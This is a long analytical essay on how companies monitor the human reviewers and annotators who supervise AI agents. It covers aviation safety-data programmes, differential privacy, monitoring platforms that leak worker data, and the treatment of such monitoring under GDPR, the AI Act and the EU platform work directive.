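Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester tested whether pilots improve without anyone being named. *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs* (2012) covers 5,194 flights by one of the FAA's own small fleets between 2006 and 2010. The programme sent all its pilots quarterly newsletters about how often flights had exceeded certain limits and how to avoid it. The researchers looked at two common problems, descending too fast near the ground and flying too fast below 10,000 feet. They compared the rates before and after a newsletter that mentioned the problem, allowing for existing trends. Of 20 comparisons, seven showed a statistically significant and lasting fall, one of them borderline, and none showed a significant rise. Chance alone would produce about one significant change in 20.

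There was no comparison fleet, so other changes at the time might explain some of the improvement. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve oversight without blaming individuals. A company could tell all its reviewers that more seeded errors get through late in a shift, then see whether the next quarter's figures improve.

The same study shows how hard it is to make people feel safe. Of the 83 pilots who answered a survey, 46% worried that their employer would use the data for discipline, although they had extremely strong protections against this. More than half worried about release under freedom of information law, which a federal rule already prevented. Their fear of lawsuits was better founded, because the FAA can't stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over data, and American courts had ruled both ways.

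Pilots had also seen managers use monitoring software against air traffic controllers. Lowe and colleagues describe how the software alerted managers whenever aircraft came too close together. It was officially meant to reduce errors, but managers routinely used it to discipline controllers, and both controllers and pilots called it the "snitch patch". A reviewer who has heard of a case like that may not believe a company's new promise, however carefully worded.

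Agreements can also break down. Under a sister scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, pilots report their own mistakes in exchange for lenient treatment. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had stopped taking part in late 2008, and those at Delta in 2006, in disputes over how fairly the airlines treated people who filed reports. Delta's programme stopped for more than two years. Both sides at each airline said they supported the idea of the programme.

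Protection also has drawbacks for other people. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day, the pilots asked for the accident to be covered by the self-reporting scheme. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2009), the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, an FAA inspector complained that the scheme had accepted the accident, and the complaint led to an audit. An agreement for AI reviewers would have to settle in advance what happens if an action they approved injures someone. It could keep routine telemetry out of disciplinary cases but let the company investigate the accident with other evidence.

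Pilots and airlines have nonetheless kept the flight data programmes going for decades. According to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, 57 operators had a programme by 2026 and four more were waiting for approval. The pilots' union, which has more than 80,000 members, wrote to the regulator in March 2026 to support the programmes. In that letter, Jangelis (2026), who chairs the union's aviation safety work, said the written plan behind each programme "helps build pilot trust".

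AI supervisors would find it hard to get the legal protections pilots have. Pilots are licensed, organised and difficult to replace, but their protections still took about ten years of discussion and rule-making, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. In parts of Europe, annotators with an employment contract may have a works council to negotiate for them, but Fairwork found no collective bargaining on the online platforms it rated.

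### A camera that keeps its data in the car

Rules for cars show another way to protect people without relying on a trusted gatekeeper. Since 7 July 2026, every new car, van, lorry and bus in the EU has needed a system that warns distracted drivers, under the European Commission's delegated regulation of 13 July 2023. New models have needed one since 2024. The system may use a camera, but the Commission's technical annex forbids it to identify the driver. It may keep only the data it needs to work, and those data must stay inside the system. EU law requires the system to delete them immediately after processing and bars third parties from accessing them at any time.

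A separate system warns drivers who are getting drowsy. Its rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), have been in force for longer. The Commission's draft annex required the system to work without facial recognition or any other biometric information.

A haulage company therefore can't use the compulsory system to rank its drivers. It might still fit a second camera, since these rules cover only the built-in one.

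For a reviewer, the equivalent would be a program that detects 50 quick approvals in a row, suggests a break and then deletes the data. This would help reviewers who want to do the job well, but it would do little about those who ignore the warnings, and an auditor would have no evidence that anybody had been paying attention.

The same secrecy makes the car systems hard to evaluate. Researchers can compare crash rates in vehicles with and without them, but can't look up whether a particular driver received a warning before a crash. Distraction warnings have been mandatory in all new vehicles for only five months, too short for crash statistics to show much.

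### Why France forbids profiling judges

French judges have the opposite problem because France publishes court decisions, usually with the judge's name. Anyone with the right software could calculate how often each judge rejects asylum claims. The Conseil d'État (2021), France's highest administrative court, identifies Article 33 of a law of 23 March 2019 as the basis for publishing decisions. The same article also restricts what people can do with them. Before the law passed, the government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the bill would ban reusing judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work.

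The ban also protects court clerks, and breaking it is a crime. The Assemblée nationale amendment that set out the penalties gave profiling and ranking as the reason. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, a developer of court-analytics software, recalls that judges' unions had raised such concerns. An official inquiry warned that scores for individual judges would let people shop for a favourable court or campaign against particular judges. The developer adds that judges' names contributed nothing to the kind of analysis the software did.

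This approach suits records that a company has to keep anyway. The company may need a reviewer's name on each approval for security, so an agreement could keep the name but forbid anyone to use it to score the reviewer. But the ban would also protect a reviewer who approves everything, just as the French law makes it harder to expose a judge who treats one group of people unfairly.

It is also hard to know whether people obey such a rule. Even if the French ban stops people from publishing rankings of judges, a law firm could still keep one in a private spreadsheet. A manager could do the same with reviewers' approval times, and the reviewers would be even less likely to find out.

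### Where codes, groups and local processing fail

Technical safeguards can make a promise harder to break. The simplest is a pseudonym, a code that replaces the reviewer's name, but it does not hide the pattern of the person's work. Suppose each of 200 reviewers has an even chance of working on each of ten days, independently of the other days, and a manager knows which days one of them worked. About four times in five, no other reviewer will have the same pattern, so the manager can identify that person's code from the dates alone.

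Keystroke logs are even easier to match. People differ in how long they hold down each key and how quickly they move to the next, and some security software uses this rhythm to check who is typing. A company that has both a coded log and a typing sample under someone's name could compare the two. Deleting the letters but keeping the times would not help, because the times identify the person. IFALPA's template warns more generally that a combination of different data might identify a pilot, and it requires the airline and the union to agree on what counts as identifiable.

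Another safeguard is a minimum group size, such as a rule that managers see results only for teams of at least ten. This fails when the group changes. If a report shows 12 quick approvers in a team of 20, and the next shows 13 in a team of 21 after one person joined, the newcomer is probably a quick approver. It also fails when everyone in the group behaves the same way. A report that all ten members of a team approve quickly identifies each of them as a quick approver.

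On-device processing applies the closed loop to a computer. The reviewer's machine could analyse the clicks and pauses itself and send the company only a yes or no. There would then be no central store of raw recordings, like the one at Meta, for an unauthorised colleague to open. But the employer usually controls the machine and could update the software to send more, and most reviewers would have no way of noticing. Even a one-word result such as "tired" can harm a reviewer if it is sent with their name.

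### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy deals with the weaknesses of group totals by adding a calculated amount of random error. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 200 reviewers often approve changes in under 5 seconds. Each reviewer contributes one yes or no, and the true total is 80. Before anyone sees it, software adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If the scale of the noise is b, the probability density of adding x is

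(1 / 2b) × exp(−|x| / b)

and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is b√2. With a scale of 1, this is about 1.4 people. The published total might be 81.2 or 78.9, and it will be within 3 of the truth 95% of the time. The company learns that about 40% of its reviewers often approve quickly, with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points.

The added noise limits what a manager can learn about one reviewer, even if the manager already knows the other 199 answers. If 79 of those are yes, the true total must be 79 or 80, depending on the last reviewer. Publishing the exact total would reveal that reviewer's answer. With noise, any published figure is at most e times (about 2.7 times) as likely under one answer as under the other. A manager who had thought a yes and a no equally likely could therefore end up no more than 73% sure of either.

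Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε). A smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a count like this one, ε is 1 divided by the scale of the noise, so here ε is 1.

Repeated reports weaken the guarantee. If the company publishes a fresh total every week and nobody's answer changes, the manager can average a year's figures. The typical error falls from 1.4 to 0.2, which is easily small enough to tell 79 from 80. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, the company has to add more noise to each report:

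| Reports per year | Noise scale | Typical error (people) | Typical error (share of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 2.8 points |
| 12 | 12 | 17.0 | 8.5 points |
| 52 | 52 | 73.5 | 36.8 points |

More refined accounting can reduce the noise when there are many reports, but more frequent reports would still be noisier. Quarterly figures would be useful to an auditor, while weekly ones would be nearly worthless. Even one report a year would be unreliable for a small team, since an error of 1.4 people is large in a team of five.

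The rule of one answer per reviewer is also essential. If the company counted quick approvals instead of people, a single reviewer might add thousands to the total. Noise of scale 1 would then hide one approval but not the reviewer's habits.

The calculation also depends on reviewers trusting whoever adds the noise, because that person or program sees the real answers first. Reviewers could instead have their own computers randomise each answer before sending it, so that the true answer is sent 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. This gives the same guarantee (ε = 1) against the company itself, but the typical error in the estimated total rises from 1.4 people to almost 14. A union gatekeeper who held the real answers and released only the noisy total would avoid most of that added error.

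### Aggregates cannot train an agent

These methods suit companies that want to check their oversight. The FAA found aggregate data more valuable than the details of a single flight for identifying the causes of systemic problems. An auditor can likewise learn from a noisy total that 40% of reviewers approve quickly, compare that figure with the share of seeded errors they catch, and ask whether the workload is too high.

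A company that wants to train an agent needs individual recordings, which aggregation removes. A model can't learn from "about 80 out of 200" which menu to open, or what an engineer noticed just before stopping an agent. If a company promises its staff that it will keep only totals, it can't use their work in the way that Meta intended.

Airlines keep detailed records of individual flights after removing the identifying details. A recording program could follow this practice more closely, but removing the reviewer's identity would often remove much of what the model was supposed to learn. A flight record consists mostly of numbers about an aircraft, whereas a screen recording may include the reviewer's name, messages and way of writing.

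Developers can partly work around this. They can train a model on each person's computer and collect only the resulting adjustments to the model, or add noise during training so that no one person's recordings have much influence. But the adjustments can reveal what was in the recordings, and noise tends to make rare examples harder to learn from. Bosworth wanted agents to learn from the moments when a person felt the need to intervene, and noise makes those moments hardest to learn from when only one expert would have spotted the fault.

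Supporters of agreed protections would need two agreements. One could cover all reviewers and allow only totals to be released. The other would cover volunteers who are paid for their recordings and can refuse without losing work.

### Nine monitoring platforms

All of these safeguards depend on the company knowing where its data go. Researchers at Northeastern, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026). According to Bussewitz, they signed up as an employer on nine widely used monitoring platforms, then logged in as a worker and captured what the software sent out.

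All nine platforms sent identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The researchers counted 104 cases through web browsers and 39 through mobile apps. Counting companies that received data both ways only once leaves 121 cases. Of these, 76 involved managers' accounts and 45 involved workers' accounts, so the platforms also exposed the people doing the monitoring.

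The platforms also sent information about online activity, such as internet addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside web domains. Each platform contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine could track a worker's location at any time, even when the app was in the background, and three could require access to a phone's motion sensors before a worker clocked in.

These numbers don't show what the recipients did with the data. Some probably provided ordinary services, such as payments or customer support, and several domains can belong to one company, as google.com and googletagmanager.com do. The published findings don't report that the platforms passed on screenshots or keystrokes. But they show that an employer can keep its promises to its staff and still expose their data through the software it buys.

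Most of the safeguards would not have prevented these transfers. Replacing names with codes, setting minimum group sizes and adding noise protect only the employer's reports, and by then the platform has already sent out the worker's email address. A genuine closed loop would have stopped them, but the worker would need some way to check that it was closed.

Reading the privacy policy would not have told workers everyone who received their data. Only two of the nine companies, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, publicly listed the outside companies that received data, and the researchers found that both lists were incomplete. Hubstaff and Time Doctor are the programs that xAI told its tutors to install and that Appen used until 2025. The researchers want lawmakers to ban selling or sharing worker data, keeping it indefinitely, and collecting sensitive kinds of data.

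A negotiated agreement could deal with some of this without a new law. IFALPA's template already requires an airline to tell the union whenever it gives de-identified data to a third party, and to get the union's agreement before handing over data that someone could link to a specific flight. A similar clause for AI supervisors would have to bind the software supplier as well as the employer. It should also let the workers' representatives repeat the researchers' test after every major update, by logging in as a worker and capturing what the software sends.

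## What European law allows

European regulators seldom accept an employee's consent as a legal basis for recording that person's work. Recording can still be lawful on other grounds under the GDPR, and the most useful one for telemetry is legitimate interest. It can support a modest log that a company keeps to check whether reviewers catch errors, but it is much weaker support for recording the same reviewers to train a model.

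The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU and to foreign companies that monitor what people in the EU do. An American software company that logs the approvals of a contract reviewer in Lisbon therefore has to comply. But the GDPR is open to interpretation on when employers may monitor their staff, according to *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's briefing for members of the European Parliament. The leading cases concern warehouses, offices and schools, so anyone advising a company that records AI supervisors has to argue by analogy.

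### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

The GDPR requires consent to be free and informed, and Article 7 sets further conditions. The company must be able to prove that the person agreed. It must ask for consent separately from the other terms of a contract and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Whether consent is free depends partly on whether the company made the contract conditional on consent to the use of data that the contract didn't require. The GDPR's preamble adds that consent should not be the legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the two parties.

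The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these rules to the workplace in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It concluded that employers can't rely on consent for most uses of staff data, because employees will fear the consequences of refusing. It allowed exceptions. In the Board's example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who does mind gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building until filming ends.

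The reviewer who ticked a consent box on the first day had no equivalent position to move to if they refused to be recorded. Being a contractor rather than an employee makes little difference, because an imbalance of power can undermine consent under the GDPR whatever the person's job title. A contractor with a separate income is less dependent on the work and so more likely to be able to give valid consent.

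Companies have reason to avoid relying on consent, because people can withdraw it. When someone does, the company has to stop using the recordings and normally has to delete them if it has no other legal basis for keeping them. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, but a developer that trains new models every few months would have to keep removing people's recordings from its training data.

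The European Parliament wants to go further than the Board. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), its resolution of 17 December, it called free consent "highly unlikely" where there is a clear imbalance, and concluded that consent should not be a lawful ground for automated monitoring at work. The Board's guidelines leave room for engineers to volunteer to record their work for extra pay, if colleagues who refuse lose nothing. The resolution isn't law, but if it became law, it could prevent such a scheme.

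The other legal bases apply only in particular cases. An employer can rely on the contract for data it needs to perform the contract, such as the hours of someone paid by the hour, but paying that person rarely requires screenshots. A legal duty covers only the logs that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Public authorities can rely on their public tasks, and they need to, because the GDPR doesn't let them use legitimate interest for those tasks.

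### Checking oversight under legitimate interest

Checking whether reviewers catch dangerous code is clearly a legitimate aim, so the argument will be about the other two parts of the legitimate interest test, necessity and balance.

Need has to be judged separately for each field of data. The company can easily justify recording who approved which change, because it may have to trace a fault or a security breach. Waiting time is harder to justify, because planted errors test reviewers more directly, though a run of two-second approvals might help explain why a reviewer missed one. Scroll depth would be difficult to justify without evidence that it predicts good review. The company almost certainly could not justify screenshots, since it can learn what it needs without them.

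The balance depends on what the reviewer could reasonably expect and what might happen to them. A company can defend a log much more easily if it has explained the log to reviewers, lets only an audit team open it and deletes it within days than if a manager consults it when contracts come up for renewal.

A French case about Amazon's warehouses closely resembles the two-second approval. Amazon calculated indicators from the scans workers made with handheld scanners. After inspections in November 2019, the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that the CNIL found it illegal to track how long scanners were inactive and excessive to measure how fast people scanned items.

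Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, which ruled on 23 December 2025. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court accepted three indicators that the CNIL had rejected. One, the "stow machine gun", flags a worker who scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while shelving them. Another records when a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes, and the third covers inactivity just before and after breaks.

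The court accepted the 1.25-second alert because its purpose was to find items workers had stored wrongly, and it didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed. The alert also applied to only one of the four main warehouse tasks. A company could make nearly the same argument for an alert about very fast code approvals. Someone who approves a 400-line change in two seconds may have made a mistake, and the alert would encourage them to slow down.

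The argument is weaker for a system that stores every waiting time. Amazon's indicators flagged unusual events, and the ten-minute threshold excluded ordinary pauses. To stay close to what the court allowed, a company could flag very fast approvals of large or risky changes and discard the rest of the timing data.

The court ruled against Amazon on storage because it had kept every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed each of them for that long. This broke the rule of data minimisation, which limits a company to the data its purpose requires. The court called the breach serious negligence and set the fine at €15 million, taking into account several other violations Amazon hadn't contested, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly. Because the burden of proof is on the company, one that keeps scroll depth for a year because storage is cheap would have to explain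 why it needed the data for that long.

### The same log as training data

In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a purely commercial interest can also count as legitimate if it is lawful. The case concerned a Dutch tennis federation that had passed its members' details to sponsors for money. The Court said the federation had to show that it needed to share the details without asking its members, and pointed out that it could have told them beforehand and asked whether they agreed.

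Any company that records all its reviewers to train a model would have to explain why volunteers wouldn't be enough. Chang and colleagues obtained useful mouse data from paid volunteers, and Andrew Bosworth said that Meta was collecting too much similar data. The company might reply that volunteers avoid recording their hardest work, which is also the most useful, or that too few people would volunteer. It could test both claims with a voluntary pilot before recording everyone.

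The tennis ruling treats asking people as the less intrusive alternative, but the Board doubts that employees can answer freely. A company can satisfy both only by ensuring that employees who refuse face no consequences, as the employer did in the film crew example. Not telling managers who refused would help.

The balance of interests is also less favorable to the company when it uses the recordings for training. People who check code for a living can expect someone to check their approvals, but they are much less likely to expect their hesitations to be used to build a product, and the effects of training are harder to undo. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone whose data a company handles on the basis of legitimate interest can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. A company that truly can't tell whose records are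 whose, as Meta said of its recordings, is excused from some requests, unless the person supplies details that make identification possible.

Training can still be lawful. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing AI models, subject to the usual tests. It also warned that regulators could order a developer to erase unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself. A developer would have a reasonable case for training on a reviewer's "accept" and the code it refers to, with the reviewer's name removed, because the finished decision is part of the work.

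These are the likeliest results for a typical company, though a court could disagree about any of them:

| Record | To check oversight | To train a model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Lawful, with the reviewer's name | Defensible without the name |
| Waiting time | Defensible for unusual cases, if soon deleted | Doubtful unless people can refuse freely |
| Scroll depth | Weak without evidence that it predicts caught errors | Doubtful unless people can refuse freely |
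| Keystrokes and screenshots | Very hard to justify | Volunteers only |
| Face or gaze video | Very hard to justify | Volunteers only |

### Collected for one purpose, used for another

Many companies will already have logs before they think of training a model on them. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for deciding whether this new purpose is compatible with the original one, including the link between the two, the relationship between the company and the person, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the person, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

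If the company logged waiting times for an audit, using them to adjust reviewers' workload is closely related to that purpose and probably helps the reviewers. Using them in contract renewals has much worse consequences for the reviewers. Training a commercial model on them falls between the two. Removing names makes this easier to justify, but auditing people has little to do with building a product that may replace them.

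European regulators said in a 2013 opinion on the law that preceded the GDPR that a company cannot avoid the problem by stating a very broad purpose at the start. The opinion gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. The wording beside the reviewer's tick box, "quality and security purposes", is at least as vague.

Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as firing them. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers. A platform that automatically closed annotators' accounts when their speed or accuracy fell below a threshold would run a similar risk.

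A company has to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any recording likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the recording, explains why it is necessary and sets out how the company will reduce the risks. Under regulators' guidelines, systematic monitoring and the involvement of a vulnerable group, such as employees, are both warning signs, and two signs usually mean that an assessment is required. The company should also ask the people affected for their views where appropriate. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain, the company has to consult the regulator before it starts.

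### Faces, typing rhythms and medical appointments

A company's legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using some kinds of data. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, union membership, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain duties under employment law.

Article 9's ban covers biometric data when a company uses it to uniquely identify someone. A program that checks from an annotator's typing rhythm that the right person is at the keyboard falls under the ban. A gaze tracker that records only which line of code a reviewer looked at may not, although the webcam video shows the reviewer's face and is still personal data. A fatigue score might count as health data, depending on what it reveals. The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly, to cover sensitive facts that a company could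 infer.

Screen recording can capture sensitive data covered by Article 9 even when the company isn't looking for it. Some of Meta's employees had opened medical information on their work computers, and a screenshot of a union email would show who belongs to the union. In a 2023 judgment about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, the Court said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, Article 9's ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A company that records thousands of people's screens will find it very hard to exclude every sensitive item. This may be the biggest legal obstacle in Europe to copying what Meta did in the United States, and better notices or a better business case wouldn't remove it.

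### Secret and sweeping recording

Courts had limited the monitoring of office computers before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. When he said he had used the account only for work, the company produced 45 pages of transcripts that included messages to his brother and his fiancée. It then dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

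In September 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life. He knew about the ban, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance that it would monitor his messages or might read them. They also hadn't properly examined whether it had a good reason, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". An employer that relied on Bosworth's suggestion that worried staff avoid checking personal email at work would have a weak defence before this court.

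Two months earlier, Germany's Federal Labour Court had ruled on a web developer whose employer had installed a keylogger that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The employer had announced that it would log the use of its systems. It fired him after the logs showed private activity, and he admitted to a small amount of it, mostly during breaks. The court threw out the dismissal and refused to let the employer use the logs as evidence. German law at the time required a concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty before an employer could record someone this way, and the employer had none when it installed the program. The court also did not treat the developer's failure to object to the announcement as consent.

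The ruling concerned recording someone to catch misconduct, so it doesn't prohibit every record of typing. Still, it suggests that an employer doesn't make a keylogger lawful by announcing it to the whole staff and waiting for complaints.

In December 2024, the CNIL fined a small French property company €40,000 in a case involving software much like Hubstaff and Time Doctor. The program counted employees as inactive if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, and the company could deduct unexplained gaps from their pay. The program also took regular screenshots, and a camera continuously recorded video and sound in the office. The CNIL pointed out that employees in a meeting or on the phone are working even when their mouse isn't moving, so the program didn't measure working time reliably. The company also hadn't carried out an impact assessment.

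The CNIL's reasoning could help reviewers, because reading code doesn't require much mouse movement. It is compatible with Amazon's partial victory, because warehouse workers have to scan every item. Scanner activity is therefore a better guide to whether they are working than mouse movement is for someone whose job is to think.

### What a works council can demand

Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries adopt more specific rules for employee data, by law or through collective agreements, including works agreements. The Court of Justice has limited this power twice.

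In case C-34/21, decided in March 2023, teachers' representatives in the German state of Hesse objected to live-streamed lessons during the pandemic. The education ministry had asked for the consent of pupils or their parents but not of the teachers, because it believed state law already allowed the streaming. The Court said a national rule must do more than repeat the GDPR's general conditions and must include specific measures to protect employees' dignity and rights. National courts must set aside a rule that lacks these measures unless it qualifies as a legal basis in some other way. The ruling also cast doubt on a similarly worded clause in German federal law that employers had used for years.

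Case C-65/23, decided in December 2024, concerned a works agreement between a German company and its works council. The agreement set out which staff data the company could transfer to its parent company's servers while testing Workday, a cloud program for personnel management. The company transferred more than that, including salary details and home addresses. The Court ruled that a works agreement must itself meet the GDPR's requirements on necessity and legal basis, and that judges can review it fully. The Federal Labour Court later awarded €200 in damages to the employee who had sued.

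A works council therefore can't waive its members' rights. If the council approved continuous screenshots in exchange for a pay rise, an individual reviewer could still challenge them. But as the €200 award shows, an individual victory may cost the employer very little, so the council's power to stop a system before it starts is more useful to most employees.

In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "intended" to mean "capable", so an employer can't avoid negotiating by promising not to look at the data. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, so the council can delay and shape a system but can't veto it permanently.

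Coding agents that log how developers work seem to fit this rule well. A German employer that introduced Claude Code through company accounts would probably have to negotiate with its works council first. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council had no right to block ChatGPT when staff used it in a browser with their own private accounts, because the employer couldn't see the data. So the council's rights may depend on who holds the account.

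Such negotiations can benefit both sides. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains from new technology. Three firms are too few to show that this happens generally. Aloisi and De Stefano also argue that consultation helps little if managers tell workers about a system shortly before installing it.

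Many supervisors have no works council. In Germany, staff in workplaces with at least five permanent employees can elect one, but many haven't, and the council doesn't represent genuinely self-employed reviewers. The company in the running example could have strict rules for its own developers' logs and none for the logs of the contractor who checks the same code.

### Guidance in Britain

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The ICO thinks consent is usually the wrong legal basis for monitoring because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers. It tells employers to choose the least intrusive method that works and says keystroke monitoring will probably need an impact assessment. It also notes that people can expect more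 privacy at home than in an office, which matters for the many annotators and reviewers who work from home.

In February 2024 the ICO enforced these principles against Serco Leisure, ordering it to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. Serco hadn't offered staff a clear alternative, although less intrusive ones such as ID cards were available.

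The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed British restrictions on automated decisions and listed some "recognised" legitimate interests, such as detecting crime, for which a company no longer has to do the balancing exercise. Neither AI training nor routine quality control is on that list, so a British company would still have to weigh its interests against the reviewer's.

### Annotators who work through platforms

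Self-employed annotators have the least bargaining power, and an EU directive on platform work now protects them more specifically than the GDPR does. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers any platform that organises paid work by individuals at a customer's request, operates at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work itself can be done online or in person, so the directive covers labelling platforms as well as food delivery.

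Whether the directive applies depends on where the person works. A Californian labelling platform has to follow it for an annotator in Lisbon, but a platform based in Berlin doesn't have to for one in Nairobi. Annotators hired through a subcontractor should get the same protection as those who work with the platform directly, which matters because the industry has such long chains of middlemen. The directive doesn't cover reviewers on a software company's own payroll, and probably doesn't cover a contractor the company found without a platform.

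Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated systems to do any of the following:

- process data about a person's emotional or psychological state
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
- collect data while the person is not working or offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union
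- infer sensitive facts such as health, disability, religion or migration status
- establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with a database

These bans would stop several practices that supervisors have complained about. Tracking software on an annotator's own laptop could not collect anything after the shift ended. A screenshot that caught a chat with another annotator would probably break the rule on private conversations. Webcam software that estimates mood would be illegal, and fatigue scores would be very risky legally.

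The directive is less clear about implicit feedback. A program that treats a long pause as doubt about which answer is better is inferring what is going on in the annotator's mind. A worker could argue that doubt is a psychological state. A platform would reply that it is measuring a preference between two chatbot answers, which is what it pays annotators to provide. The platform's argument seems better when it uses the pauses to measure that preference, but weaker if it also uses them to decide that an annotator has lost concentration.

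Article 7 makes no exception for people who consent, so consent can't make any of the listed practices lawful. Mondaq's *The gig is up* goes further and describes the directive as expressly prohibiting platforms from relying on workers' consent when they process personal data.

Platforms must also tell each person in writing, by the first working day, what they monitor, why, and who receives the data, and they must do so again before changes that affect monitoring. Because the directive treats automated monitoring as high-risk, the platform must carry out an impact assessment, ask workers for their views, and give the result to their representatives. Only a human may suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The Peruvian annotator who waited four months for an explanation would have had a right to one if they had been working in the EU.

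European law also requires a platform to appoint people to oversee its automated systems, with the authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing that job, so it can't punish an overseer for overruling the software too often. The rule doesn't cover annotators who disagree with an AI system's answers, though the reason for it applies to them too, because people who can lose their income for disagreeing with a machine are poor checks on it.

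Most of this is not yet in force. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, who counted three countries with the directive in national law the day before the deadline, report that eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not even published a draft.

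On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can take late countries to court, where they may face fines. But a directive doesn't normally bind a private company until national law puts it into effect, so an annotator in Munich has to rely mainly on the GDPR until Germany acts.

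### The AI Act's ban on reading emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data in any workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers emotions inferred from the way someone types, as well as from their face or voice. It does not cover emotions inferred from the content of a written message, because the text isn't biometric data.

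A company therefore can't use a webcam to score how bored or frustrated its reviewers are. The Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so a drowsiness warning for reviewers would fall outside the ban, although the GDPR would still apply. It is less clear whether the ban covers detecting a reviewer's doubt about a line of code. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions as well as emotions, but neither the definition nor the examples in the preamble mention such doubt. Waiting times and scroll depth are unlikely to be biometric data, so the ban would rarely affect the two-second log entry.

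The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using one. A plain log of approvals isn't an AI system, but a program that learned from the log to rank reviewers probably would be. Pape observes that the Act places much lighter duties on employers than on the companies that develop such systems, and Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the Act doesn't cover software outside its definition of AI.

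The duty to inform was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Employers would still have to tell staff about monitoring during any delay, because the GDPR already requires them to explain what personal data they collect and why.

### Proposals that pull in opposite directions

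The proposal to postpone came with another that would amend the GDPR. It would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, subject to the balancing exercise and to safeguards such as an unconditional right to object. It would also exempt developers from parts of Article 9 when sensitive data remain in a training set despite their efforts to keep them out.

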